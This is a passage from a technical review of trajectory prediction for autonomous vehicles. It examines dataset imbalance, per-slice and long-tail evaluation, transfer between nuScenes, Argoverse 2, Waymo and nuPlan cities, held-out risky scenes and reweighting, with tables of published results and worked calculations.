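Unequal group sizes can also change which kind of predictor does best. In *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents*, de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that neural networks did better than a simpler method, which stores the typical speeds and directions at each spot, on an indoor dataset with groups of fairly equal size. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, where some types of road user are much more common than others, the simpler method was more accurate than their generative networks.

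It is often most useful to count combinations of labels, since a dataset can have plenty of turns and plenty of cyclists but few turning cyclists. *AXE* combines six kinds of speed change, five kinds of steering and eight kinds of surrounding traffic into 240 cells. It identifies cells with few clips in one collection and takes clips for exactly those cells from another. Its labels describe the recording vehicle, so trajectory prediction would require repeating the labeling and counting for every road user in the scene.

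### Why dataset counts are not road frequencies

Searching recordings for interesting scenes, as the Waymo and Argoverse 2 teams did, changes the counts by an amount that is hard to work out afterwards. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 cars on the road turn, and that a team keeps every turn but only a quarter of the straight drives. The dataset then contains 100 turns and 225 straight drives, so 31% of it is turns. To recover the true share of 10% from these counts, a researcher has to know the two selection rates and count each straight drive four times.

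In that example the team selected data by what the cars did next, so a network trained on that data overestimates the probability of a turn, as it would after a base-rate shift. Selecting by place has a milder effect, because drivers in the chosen places still behave as they normally do there. *Beyond Features* notes that Argoverse 2 favours city centres. Its fastest vehicles travel at about 70 km/h, compared with about 150 km/h in the paper's own dataset, which includes country roads and motorways. A slice of Argoverse 2 for speeds above 100 km/h would be empty, even though such speeds are common on motorways.

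Some researchers rebalance the data. *X-TRACK* (2025) uses highD and NGSIM, two sets of motorway recordings in which most vehicles keep their lane, and takes equal numbers of each scenario type before splitting them into training, validation and test sets. The test set has the same artificial balance as the training set, so a good score on it cannot show whether the predictor now forecasts too many lane changes on a real motorway.

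Datasets also differ in how much danger they contain. Navarro and colleagues took each scene, let one road user at a time carry on at constant speed, as if it had failed to react, and recorded which change made the scene most dangerous. In 34.4% of Waymo scenes, 28.3% of Argoverse 2 scenes and 19.7% of nuPlan scenes, the greatest danger came when the recording vehicle failed to react. They suspect that denser vehicle traffic explains much of the difference. Because the datasets differ, the most critical 5% of scenes in one are not equivalent to the most critical 5% in another.

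To estimate how often each case occurs on the road, a developer needs a random sample of driving hours from the place where the vehicle will drive, labelled by the same rules as the training data. Even such a sample leaves out the worst cases. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* that their data contain no fatal collisions.

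### What the overall average concealed at Uber

The 2019 Uber study shows clearly what scoring groups separately can reveal, although its predictor, RasterNet, is long out of date. Niedoba and colleagues recorded 240 hours of driving and scored the most probable path for each vehicle. They retrained the network with every turn counting double in the loss, and once more with an additional penalty for paths that leave the lanes a vehicle could legally reach. The table gives mean errors in metres for predictions six seconds ahead.

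| Training | All | Straight | Turning | Turning, sideways part | Turning, distance off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.79 | 4.54 | 7.50 | 3.12 | 0.39 |
| Turns count double | 4.79 | 4.59 | 6.97 | 2.90 | 0.44 |
| Also with off-road penalty | 4.91 | 4.72 | 7.03 | 2.75 | 0.35 |

The overall error is the average of the errors for straight driving and turns, weighted by the number of cases, so we can calculate the share of cases that were turns. If that share is q, then 4.54(1 − q) + 7.50q = 4.79, which gives q = 0.25/2.96, or about 8%. Because there were so few turns, the overall error is only 25 cm higher than the error for straight driving.

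Doubling the weight of turns reduced the turning error by 53 cm and increased the straight error by 5 cm. Because there are about eleven straight drives for every turn, these changes cancelled out and the overall error stayed at 4.79 m. A team that watched only the overall error would have concluded that reweighting had no effect. With the off-road penalty, the team would have concluded that the change was harmful, even though the network still predicted turning cars better than the original did.

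Scoring turns by distance error alone also misses some problems. After reweighting, the predicted turns ended closer to the true position but strayed further off the road, 0.44 m instead of 0.39 m. Niedoba and colleagues had introduced the off-road measure because distance errors don't account for the road layout. They also split the error into parts along and across the direction of travel. The forward part was only 1.3 times as large for turns as for straight drives, but the sideways part was five times as large. Sideways errors are more likely to disturb the planner because they can put the predicted car in the wrong lane.

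An average within a slice can also hide rare large errors. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) counted how often predictions for pedestrians were off by more than 1 m. When they trained a simple network with more emphasis on large errors, its average error over 2.4 seconds fell by 10%, from 0.210 m to 0.190 m, while the number of predictions with an average error above 1 m fell by 35%. They used data from a single junction in Aachen and chose the 1 m limit themselves, but counting large errors in each slice takes almost no extra work.

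### Slicing by what happened and by what was visible

Some of the difference between 4.54 m and 7.50 m comes from the scoring method rather than imbalance. The Uber study grouped vehicles by what they went on to do and scored only one predicted path for each. If 31% of slowing cars turn, as in the earlier example, even a perfect predictor's most probable path goes straight, so every car that turns adds a large error to the turning group. More data would not remove this error. Scoring the best of several predicted paths avoids most of the problem if one of them covers the turn.

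Grouping cases by what the cars later did is even more misleading for probabilities. Among cars that turned, a perfectly calibrated predictor still gives turning an average probability below 100%, so it seems to underestimate turns. Among cars that went straight, it seems to overestimate them. A calibration check needs slices defined by what the predictor could see at the time, such as all cars that slow down before a junction with a side street. In that slice, the average predicted probability of a turn should match the share of cars that turned. Averaging signed errors over the same slice can also show whether the predictor always expects cars to brake later than they do.

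A slice may have a large error because it is difficult, rather than because it has too few training examples. A developer can test this by retraining the network with half of that slice's training examples left out. If the error rises a lot, the slice is probably short of data and more examples should help. If it hardly changes, the developer should look at the inputs or the loss before paying for more recordings.

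### Rare, hard and dangerous cases

With labels such as "left turn", researchers can only find problems that someone thought of in advance. They therefore also try to pick out the long tail directly, by scoring every case and taking the top few percent. The scores they use measure quite different things.

*CDKFormer* (Lian, Zhang and Li, 2025) measures rarity by fitting six bell-shaped clusters to the endpoints of all paths. A path that ends far from every cluster is rare. Makansi and colleagues measure difficulty with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates a road user's current motion from its noisy track. They extrapolate that motion, and the further the true path departs from the extrapolation, the harder the case. Other researchers measure difficulty by the error of a trained network. *TrACT* (Zhang, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli, 2024) also records how each training case's error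 varies from one pass through the data to the next. It labels a case "hard" if its error stays high throughout, "confusing" if its error is high and fluctuates, and "trained" if its error starts high and ends low. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for collision risk, based on how fast two road users approach each other relative to the distance between them.

A case can score high on one of these measures and low on the others. In a dataset of city traffic, a car driving at a steady 130 km/h on an empty motorway is very rare, but extrapolation predicts its path almost perfectly and nobody is in danger. A car that pulls away from a red light at 2 m/s² travels 36 m in six seconds, while extrapolation predicts that it will still be at the stop line. Cars pull away like this at every traffic light, and it is harmless when the road ahead is empty. A pedestrian who walks at an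 even pace into the path of an approaching car is in great danger, but their path is easy to extrapolate.

The Argoverse 2 data contain many cases like the traffic light. Lian and colleagues ranked vehicles by combining rarity with a trained network's error. In the top 10%, 73% of vehicles were going straight, compared with 88% in the bottom 10%. The top group differed mainly in that its vehicles were changing speed. A developer who looked only for turns would therefore miss nearly three-quarters of the long tail.

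Rao and colleagues scored each case in nuScenes by prediction error, collision risk and complexity of motion (sudden changes in acceleration and fast turning). They took the top cases on each score and measured how much these sets overlap. For each pair of sets, the table gives the number of cases in both as a share of the cases in either. The last row is the overlap that two unrelated scores would produce by chance.

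| Pair of scores | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error and risk | 10.7% | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Error and complexity | 13.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Risk and complexity | 17.0% | 11.4% | 5.7% |
| Two unrelated scores | 11.1% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that the scores are complementary but not strictly independent, which understates how separate error and risk are. The hardest 20% of cases overlap with the riskiest 20% only as much as chance would give. The same is true at 10%, and at 5% the overlap is below chance. Selecting the hardest cases therefore finds no more of the dangerous ones than picking at random. Their own model's final error two seconds ahead also differs between the groups, at 1.58 m on the hardest 1% of cases and only 0.40 m on the riskiest 1%, compared with 0.23 m over all cases.

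The risk score itself may account for some of this. It is the largest value of approach speed divided by distance over the whole path. When two cars pass each other in neighbouring lanes, 3.5 m apart and each doing 10 m/s, the score peaks at 2.9 per second, the same as for a head-on approach at those speeds from 7 m away. Ordinary two-way traffic can therefore rank among the riskiest cases. It is worth watching a few dozen of the highest-scoring scenes before using any such score.

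### Choosing the test cases by a model's own errors

Zhang and colleagues choose their hardest test cases by running a baseline network and selecting the cases where its final error is largest. They then compare new methods with that baseline on the same cases, which is circular. Suppose two equally good predictors, A and B, each have an error of 10 m on 5% of cases and 1 m on the rest, and their failures are independent. On the cases where A fails, A's error is 10 m and B's averages 1.45 m, so B appears 86% better. If half of their failures coincide, B still appears 45% better. Choosing the cases by B's errors would make A appear better.

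The selection also varies from one training run to another. Zhang and colleagues report two sets of results for the same baseline on nuScenes, one from an earlier paper and one of their own. The final error over all cases is 0.32 m in both sets, but the error on the "top 1%" is 3.09 m in one and 4.43 m in the other. This difference is larger than the improvements many papers report.

*Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) instead scores each model on its own worst cases. This is fairer, but the models are no longer tested on the same cases. Rao and colleagues report both kinds of test. On the 1% of cases ranked hardest using an older network, Trajectron++, their model's final error is 28.8% lower than that of the best competitor. When each model is scored on its own worst 1%, the error is 8.4% lower. The two tests also differ in the competitors, the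 time horizon and the number of paths, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole difference.

A model's own errors are still the right guide when the aim is to improve that model. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) updates its list of failures after every pass through the training data. It argues that small clusters and large Kalman errors often don't match what the network gets wrong, which is a good reason to search the training set using the model's errors. For comparing models, the test cases should come from a rule that involves none of them, such as manoeuvre labels or the Kalman filter. However, the Kalman filter ignores the map, so it counts a car on a winding road as hard even if there is only one way to go.

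### How little a small slice can show

A predictor that misses none of 100 test U-turns could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of no misses in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a predictor misses none of n cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 U-turns without a miss.

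This assumes that the cases are independent, which they rarely are in recorded traffic. Uber's 240 hours yielded 7.8 million vehicle examples, about nine for every second of driving, so many of them must show the same car moments apart. A hundred U-turn examples might come from eight cars at two junctions. It is safer to count cars and junctions, and to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole scenes instead of single examples.

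Mean errors also need confidence intervals. If the errors in a slice of 100 independent turns have a standard deviation of 6 m, the 95% interval extends about 1.2 m to either side of their mean, which is more than twice Uber's 53 cm improvement from reweighting. Niedoba and colleagues give no intervals. Comparing two models case by case usually narrows the interval for the difference between them, because both tend to have large errors on the same turns.

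Finer labels make these problems worse because they create more groups to test and leave fewer examples in each. Among *AXE*'s 240 cells, about 12 would look significantly bad at the 5% level even if the predictor were equally good in all of them, so a suspicious cell needs a second test on fresh recordings. Cyclist groups become too small sooner than groups of more common road users. If a tenth of the 2,995 target cyclists in Argoverse 2 were held out for testing and one in eight of those turned, the test set would contain 37 turning cyclists. Even if the predictor missed none of them, its true miss rate for turning cyclists could still be 8%.

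## Measuring the loss of accuracy in new places and situations

A test set from Pittsburgh contains no left-hand traffic, so a developer cannot use it, even divided into fine subsets, to measure how much accuracy a predictor loses in Singapore, where vehicles drive on the left. That requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ from the training data in a known way. Some researchers train a predictor on one dataset and test it on another. Others divide a single dataset by a chosen property, such as how dangerous the scenes are, and reserve the cases at one end for testing.

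Testing a model on a second dataset more closely resembles moving a vehicle to a new city, but the sensors, tracking software, map format and rules for selecting scenes change along with the streets. Dividing one dataset into training and test scenes by a chosen property, such as risk, keeps the sensors, software and map format the same. However, the result applies only to that property. For example, a test on the riskiest scenes from six US cities does not measure accuracy in a seventh city.

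### Making two datasets comparable

Before running a predictor on a second dataset, researchers have to harmonise the two datasets, which means giving them the same task. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) harmonise datasets in different ways.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Feng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
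|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 s | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| Horizon | 6 s | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 4.1 s |
| Map | points about 1 m apart | points 0.2–2 m apart | points about 0.5 m apart | points 0.5 m apart | lane centre lines and crosswalks only |
| Scored road users | vehicles | one per scene | up to eight per scene | vehicles only | one per scene |

Comparisons of accuracy should use the same prediction horizon because errors grow with time. Yao's 2026 dissertation, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, reports that QCNet, a predictor designed for Argoverse 2, has a minFDE of 0.70 m at 4.1 seconds on that dataset's validation set and 1.24 m at six seconds on its test set.

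A difference in history length between training and testing is a distribution shift. If a predictor trained on five seconds of history receives only one, the test mainly measures how well it handles missing input. Changing the history length also changes when the prediction starts. A Waymo scene lasts 9.1 seconds, so using the first five as history leaves 4.1 to predict and starts the prediction at a different point in the manoeuvre than the dataset's makers intended.

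Map features that only one dataset provides have to be removed. Waymo's map has no lane boundaries inside junctions and doesn't mark which lanes belong to a junction, so Yao and colleagues removed both features from Argoverse 2. According to the dissertation, this hardly changed QCNet's accuracy on Argoverse 2. Other differences are harder to remove. Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane as two end points, while Waymo stores it as a row of points, and Waymo's lane segments are longer and more curved. A network can learn such conventions even where the roads are alike. Feng and colleagues resampled the points, which evens out their spacing but doesn't change how each dataset divides roads into segments.

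Results also depend on which road users are chosen for prediction. Argoverse 2 marks one per scene, which the sensors follow throughout. Waymo's list of road users to predict can include the recording vehicle, whose track is much less noisy than the others, and road users that drop out of view. Yao and colleagues used the first one on the list that was fully observed and not the recording vehicle. Feng and colleagues kept all the vehicles that each dataset marks for prediction, so differences between the datasets' selection rules still affect their results. They also treat all tracks as having ten positions per second. nuScenes is labelled only twice a second, so four in five of its positions are presumably interpolated, which makes the motion look smoother than it was.

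### Transfer between three datasets

Feng and colleagues trained three predictors on each dataset in turn and tested them on all three datasets. The table gives the brier-minFDE of MTR, a network with 60 million parameters that won Waymo's prediction challenge in 2022. These results are out of date as a measure of predictors' accuracy, but they are still a clear example of a transfer test.

| Training data | Paths | Test on nuScenes | Test on Argoverse 2 | Test on Waymo |
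|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

MTR trained on nuScenes scores 2.86 on nuScenes and 7.38 on Waymo data (lower is better). Some of that difference could arise because Waymo's scenes are harder to predict, so models need to be compared on the same scenes. A version trained on Waymo data scores 2.13 on the Waymo scenes, so their difficulty cannot explain the 7.38.

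Comparing scores along a row can overstate the loss of accuracy. The version trained on Waymo data scores 46% worse on nuScenes (3.10) than on Waymo (2.13), but only 8% worse than the version trained on nuScenes itself, which scores 2.86 on that dataset. The nuScenes version is a weak standard, however, because it had only 32,000 training paths. MTR trained on all three datasets reaches 2.27 on nuScenes.

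Most of the gap in brier-minFDE on Waymo data comes from distance error. The minFDE there is 6.72 m after training on nuScenes and 1.78 m after training on Waymo data. The predicted probabilities are also worse, with an average penalty (brier-minFDE minus minFDE) of 0.66 for the version trained on nuScenes and 0.35 for the version trained on Waymo data. A predictor that gave each of its six paths a probability of 1/6 would have a penalty of (5/6)² ≈ 0.69.

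The gap was smaller for pedestrians than for vehicles. AutoBot, a network with only 1.5 million parameters, scored 25% worse on Waymo's pedestrians after training on Argoverse 2 than after training on Waymo data, and 79% worse on Waymo's vehicles.

### The same recording programme in different cities

Feng and colleagues repeated the test within nuPlan to remove differences in sensors and labelling. They took 10,000 examples from each of three cities and trained AutoBot on one city at a time. The scores are again brier-minFDE.

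| Training city | Test in Pittsburgh | Test in Boston | Test in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Feng and colleagues point out that the model trained on Singapore does worst on average, as one would expect because traffic there keeps to the left. The side of the road can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on Boston does worse in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the right as it does in Boston, than in Singapore, both in absolute terms and relative to the local models.

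The loss of accuracy between two cities also depends on the direction of transfer. Compared with a local model, the loss is 0.5 when a model trained in Pittsburgh is used in Boston, and 1.7 when a model trained in Boston is used in Pittsburgh. A single measure of the difference between two cities could not capture this asymmetry. It may arise because Pittsburgh's recordings include most of what happens in Boston but not the reverse, though nobody has checked this for these samples. A developer planning to expand from one city to another has to run the test in that direction.

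### Quantity, variety and pooled training

MTR transferred best when trained on Waymo data, but that dataset is also by far the largest. Feng and colleagues therefore drew 30,000 training examples from each dataset and repeated the experiment with AutoBot. The table also includes the result for the full Waymo set.

| Training data | Test on nuScenes | Test on Argoverse 2 | Test on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
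| nuScenes, 30,000 | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2, 30,000 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo, 30,000 | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Waymo, 1.8 million | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| The three samples together | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

At equal size, Waymo data still transfer better than Argoverse 2 or nuScenes data. More data also help, but at least for AutoBot, a small network, a local sample works better than a Waymo set sixty times its size. AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 is 3.23 after training on 1.8 million Waymo examples and 2.90 after training on 30,000 local ones. The small local sample also beats the full Waymo set on nuScenes.

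Feng and colleagues attribute Waymo's advantage to variety. Waymo's share of turns is about twice that of the other two datasets. Only 24% of its paths fall in the easiest group, in which a Kalman filter's extrapolation ends within 10 m of the true position, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three datasets that differ in many other ways cannot establish it. A direct test would be to draw a Waymo sample with the same share of turns as Argoverse 2 and check whether the advantage disappears.

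Pooling the datasets helped most where local data were scarcest. After training on all three, MTR ranked first on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time, with no change to its design. On Waymo data, which make up nine-tenths of the pool, its brier-minFDE stayed at 2.13, but its miss rate rose from 0.22 to 0.33. That rise may be a misprint, since it is hard to reconcile with an unchanged minFDE and does not occur with the other two predictors.

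The next table gives MTR's brier-minFDE on nuScenes by manoeuvre, using Waymo's categories. "Straight left" and "straight right" are paths that are mostly straight but end to one side.

| Manoeuvre | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 | +4% |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | −10% |
| Straight left | 4.26 | 3.06 | −28% |
| Straight right | 4.85 | 3.13 | −35% |
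| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 | −42% |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 | −27% |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 | −59% |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 | −63% |

Predictions improved far more for turns and U-turns than for straight driving, as expected if examples of those turns had been scarce. In Feng and colleagues' figures, predictions for stationary vehicles got slightly worse, by 0.08, although they write that the pooled model is better for every type of path. The difference could be chance. It could also be a base-rate effect, if stationary vehicles are rarer among Waymo's targets than in nuScenes and the pooled model therefore expects more vehicles to move off. Either way, a developer who adds data from elsewhere should check common manoeuvres as well as rare ones.

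Pooling helped little on the more difficult of these cases. It improved the score from 4.52 to 2.97 when extrapolation was off by 30 to 50 m, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 when extrapolation was off by 50 to 100 m.

Training on the datasets one after the other gave a less balanced result. When AutoBot was trained first on 30,000 Waymo examples and then on Argoverse 2, it improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but got 0.52 worse on Waymo data. When the order was reversed, it improved by 2.06 on Waymo data but got 0.98 worse on Argoverse 2. Tests of an adapted model therefore have to include the old city if the vehicle will still drive there.

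### Argoverse 2 and Waymo in both directions

Yao and colleagues found that models trained on Waymo's 472,000 examples were less robust than models trained on Argoverse 2's 200,000, the opposite of what they had expected. They measured robustness by comparing each model's error on the other dataset with its error on the one it was trained on. They trained EP-Q, a version of their own predictor that represents paths as polynomials, on each dataset. When it was trained on Argoverse 2, the average error of its most probable path was 2% lower on Waymo than on Argoverse 2. When it was trained on Waymo, the error was 78% higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo.

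This comparison runs along the rows, so any difference in difficulty between the two test sets affects it. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* reports enough results to compare models on the same test set. The table gives minFDE in metres at 4.1 seconds, with K = 6. Forecast-MAE is another published predictor, and EP-F is a second version of Yao's predictor.

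| Model | Waymo test: local training | trained on Argoverse 2 | Loss | Argoverse 2 test: local training | trained on Waymo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.700 | 1.016 | 45% | 0.701 | 1.210 | 73% |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.829 | 1.537 | 85% | 0.792 | 1.369 | 73% |
| EP-F | 0.821 | 1.379 | 68% | 0.865 | 1.329 | 54% |
| EP-Q | 0.802 | 1.150 | 43% | 0.922 | 1.196 | 30% |

Compared this way, three of the four models lose less when they train on Waymo data. The same three also lose less in the average error of the most probable path, where EP-Q's losses become 39% when tested on Waymo and 26% when tested on Argoverse 2. QCNet is the exception, but it trained on reduced Waymo scenes, with only the nearest 50 road users and 150 map elements, because full scenes didn't fit into the available 192 GB of graphics memory.

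The comparison is also flawed because the models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict six seconds ahead and those trained on Waymo data learned to predict 4.1 seconds ahead, while all the tests use 4.1 seconds. This probably favours the Waymo models on both test sets. But Feng and colleagues, who used the same prediction horizon throughout, also found that Waymo data transfer better, even with equal numbers of examples. The surprising 2025 result therefore seems largely due to the choice of reference.

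Those models had much more training data, yet still showed losses of 30–73% on Argoverse 2. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because the longer history made Waymo's task too easy. Waymo's team chose road users that would soon do something other than carry on at constant speed. A model given one second of history has to predict the turn or the braking, but by the end of a five-second history much of it has already happened.

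They checked the first half of this argument by dividing the distance each vehicle covered in 4.1 seconds by the distance it would have covered at constant speed. A car that stays at 10 m/s covers 41 m and gets a ratio of 1. If it brakes and covers only 20.5 m, the ratio is 0.5. They did the same for sideways movement. The ratios were less spread out when prediction began after five seconds, as in the harmonised task, than when it began after 1.1, so the harmonised task is easier. They didn't test whether easier training causes the poorer transfer, which would require training the same model on Waymo segments of equal length but different difficulty.

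Feng and colleagues' results offer weak, indirect support. With only two seconds of history, most of the selected manoeuvres still lay in the future, and all three of their predictors transferred clearly better from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than the other way round. The support is weak because the two studies also differ in models, horizon and choice of vehicles.

The other explanation is noise. Yao and colleagues argue that a model trained on noisy tracks learns to cope with noise and also does well on clean tracks, while a model trained on clean tracks struggles with noisy ones. The dissertation estimates the noise in the measured distance to a vehicle 20 m away at 6.2 cm in Argoverse 2 and 2.7 cm in Waymo data. These errors grow when a model extrapolates. If it calculated speed from two positions a second apart, noise of 6.2 cm in each would put the prediction off by about 36 cm after 4.1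 seconds, compared with 16 cm for noise of 2.7 cm. A real predictor averages over five seconds of history, so the effect should be much smaller. The losses in the table are 27 to 58 cm, so noise alone probably doesn't account for them. Adding artificial noise to Waymo's tracks and retraining would settle the matter, and Yao and colleagues name controlled noise levels as a next step.

### Holding out the riskiest scenes

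Splitting a single dataset avoids the need to harmonise several. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) ranked about 170,000 Waymo scenes by risk and kept the riskiest 20% for testing. Their risk score counts close encounters in the recording and, as in *ScenarioCharacterization*, those that would have happened if a road user had failed to react. A scene in which a driver brakes in good time for a pedestrian therefore ranks as risky even though no close encounter occurred.

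MTR's scores on the usual measures barely changed. Its minADE went from 0.72 m on ordinary scenes to 0.74 m on the risky ones, and its minFDE stayed at 1.59 m. But its collision rate, the average number of other road users' recorded paths that a predicted path runs into, rose from 0.044 to 0.100. When Stoler and colleagues held out scenes with unusual road shapes instead, the collision rate fell by 15%, so an unfamiliar map doesn't necessarily make a scene dangerous.

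Even the recorded paths have a higher collision rate in risky scenes, 0.017 compared with 0.005, because road users there pass closer to one another. A prediction error of 1.6 m is harmless on an empty road but can put a predicted car into a cyclist's path on a busy one, so MTR's doubled collision rate doesn't mean that it predicts twice as badly in risky scenes. Measuring how much of the increase comes from the missing training examples would require training MTR on a random sample of all scenes and testing it on the same risky ones. *SafeShift* doesn't include that comparison.

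### Three shifts within one dataset

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) generalized this approach. One function describes each scene, for example by a number, and another uses that description to choose which scenes to hold out for testing. The researchers applied three such pairs of functions to about 45,000 Waymo scenes, holding out about 15% each time.

For the first shift, the researchers test on the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, as labeled by people for *Causal Agents*, and delete those road users before testing. For the safety shift, they hold out the scenes with the highest risk from the recording vehicle's point of view. For the road shift, they convert each map into a network of connected lanes, sort the networks into ten clusters by structure, and hold out the most distinct clusters. These are mainly long, straight roads with few crossings,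 so the predictors train on complicated layouts and are tested on simpler ones.

The tests covered AutoBot, Scene Transformer, Wayformer, a reduced version of MTR, and a naive network that receives only the vehicle's own past motion. The published averages include the naive network, so the table also gives its result separately from that of the other four. Each figure is the change in result from held-out scenes like those used in training to the test scenes.

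| Split | MinFDE, all five | MinFDE, four full predictors | MinFDE, naive network | Collision rate, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1.2% | −0.2% |
| Irrelevant road users | +21% | +23% | +12% | −22% |
| Safety | +11% | +13% | +3% | +26% |
| Roads | +13% | +17% | −5% | −5% |

A random split introduces no distribution shift, and the average loss in minFDE is under 1%, as expected. Individual results vary more, with AutoBot's collision rate changing by 7% and Wayformer's miss rate by 5%. A change of that size under one of the three shifts may therefore be due to chance.

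The naive network helps to distinguish unfamiliar scenes from difficult ones. Deleting other road users cannot affect its predictions, because it never receives them as input. Its error still rises by 12% in the scenes with many irrelevant road users, so the vehicles' motion there must be harder to predict. The deletions can therefore explain only part of the 23% increase in the full predictors' error. On the simpler roads, the naive network's error falls while the full predictors' error rises by 17%, which suggests that the unfamiliar maps increase the full predictors' error by more than 17%.

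The collision rate falls under the first shift only because the deletions leave fewer road users to hit. Under the safety shift, the collision rate rises by 26%, or by 30% for the four full predictors, while minFDE rises less than under the other two shifts. As in *SafeShift*, a developer who looked only at displacement error would mistake the most dangerous of the three shifts for the mildest.

### Quality and stability

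Navarro and colleagues condense these results into two scores per model. Both start from a ratio, the error of a reference divided by the error of the model, so values above 1 mean that the model does better than the reference. For each error measure, they calculate this ratio on familiar scenes and on test scenes and combine the two:

score = √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on test scenes)

The quality score compares a model's errors with those of the naive network on the same scenes. The stability score compares them with the model's own errors when it is trained and tested on the random split. Both scores average these comparisons over five error measures and the three shifts.

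Under the road shift, for example, Wayformer's minFDE is 2.72 m on familiar scenes and 2.93 m on test scenes, while the naive network's is 8.04 m and 7.68 m. Dividing the naive network's errors by Wayformer's gives ratios of 2.96 and 2.62, which combine into a quality score of 2.78 for this measure. On the random split, Wayformer's errors are 2.31 m and 2.33 m. Dividing these by its errors under the road shift gives 0.85 and 0.79, which combine into a stability score of 0.82.

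Averaging the published scores for the three shifts gives the following.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR (reduced) | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| Scene Transformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive network | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are almost opposite. A good predictor gets much of its accuracy from the map and the other road users, and the shifts alter both. The naive network uses neither, so it has little accuracy to lose. Stability also measures relative change, so a given increase in error counts for less when the initial error is large. Under the first shift, the naive network's minFDE rose by 1.39 m from 11.4 m, and Wayformer's rose by 0.52 m from 2.4 m. The naive network's increase was larger in metres but smaller as a percentage (12%, against 21% for Wayformer).

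Chance may also have affected the stability ranking. Every split divides the same 45,000 scenes, so if one part of a split is easier than average, the other should be harder. Yet in both parts of the road-shift split, the naive network's error is about a quarter lower than on the random split, while Wayformer's is higher. The most likely reason is that some training runs went better than others. Navarro and colleagues attribute all differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per split, and that conclusion would require several runs. The table of percentages is less affected by this problem because it compares familiar and test scenes within one run.

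Another reason to doubt AutoBot's place in both rankings is that something probably went wrong in training or scoring it. Its brier-minFDE exceeds its minFDE by 0.69 on every split, which is the penalty a model receives for giving each of six paths a probability of 1/6. Its average error is also nearly as large as its final error (2.48 m and 2.52 m on the random split), whereas the other models' average error is well under half their final error.

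The absolute error on the new scenes matters most when choosing a predictor. The naive network is the most stable of the five, but its minFDE is between 7.7 and 12.8 m, while Wayformer's stays below 3 m under all three shifts.

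## Correcting imbalance during training

When a predictor makes large errors on a manoeuvre because its training data contain few examples of it, the least demanding remedy is to give those examples more weight during training. More demanding methods change how the network represents rare cases, give them their own decoder, or generate more of them.

### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling changes how often training uses each example. Oversampling repeats rare examples, and undersampling leaves out some common ones. Reweighting uses every example once but multiplies its loss by a weight, which is usually larger for smaller groups. If 100 of 1,000 cars turn and the rest drive straight, turns count as much in total as straight drives when each turn is either used nine times or given a weight of nine. Both methods have the same average effect on the network.

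These methods take only a few lines of code, but they rely on the rare examples representing the manoeuvre well. If the 100 turns come from a handful of junctions, the network can memorise those junctions instead of learning how drivers turn. Makansi and colleagues object to oversampling for this reason. Heavy weights also make the training signal noisier. A standard way to estimate the effective number of cases is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is 1,800² / 9,000 = 360, so the 1,000 weighted cases hold about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

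Small weights can reduce the error on rare cases while barely raising it on common ones. In the 2019 Uber study, a weight of two reduced the error on turns by 7% and raised the error on straight driving by 1%. Stronger rebalancing raises the error on common cases more. Makansi and colleagues tried it on Trajectron++, a predictor from 2020, and compared it with their own contrastive method, explained below. The table gives minFDE in metres for ETH-UCY, a set of five pedestrian scenes filmed from above, and for vehicles in nuScenes. The hardest 1% are the cases where a Kalman filter's extrapolation has the largest error.

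| Training | ETH-UCY, all | ETH-UCY, hardest 1% | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
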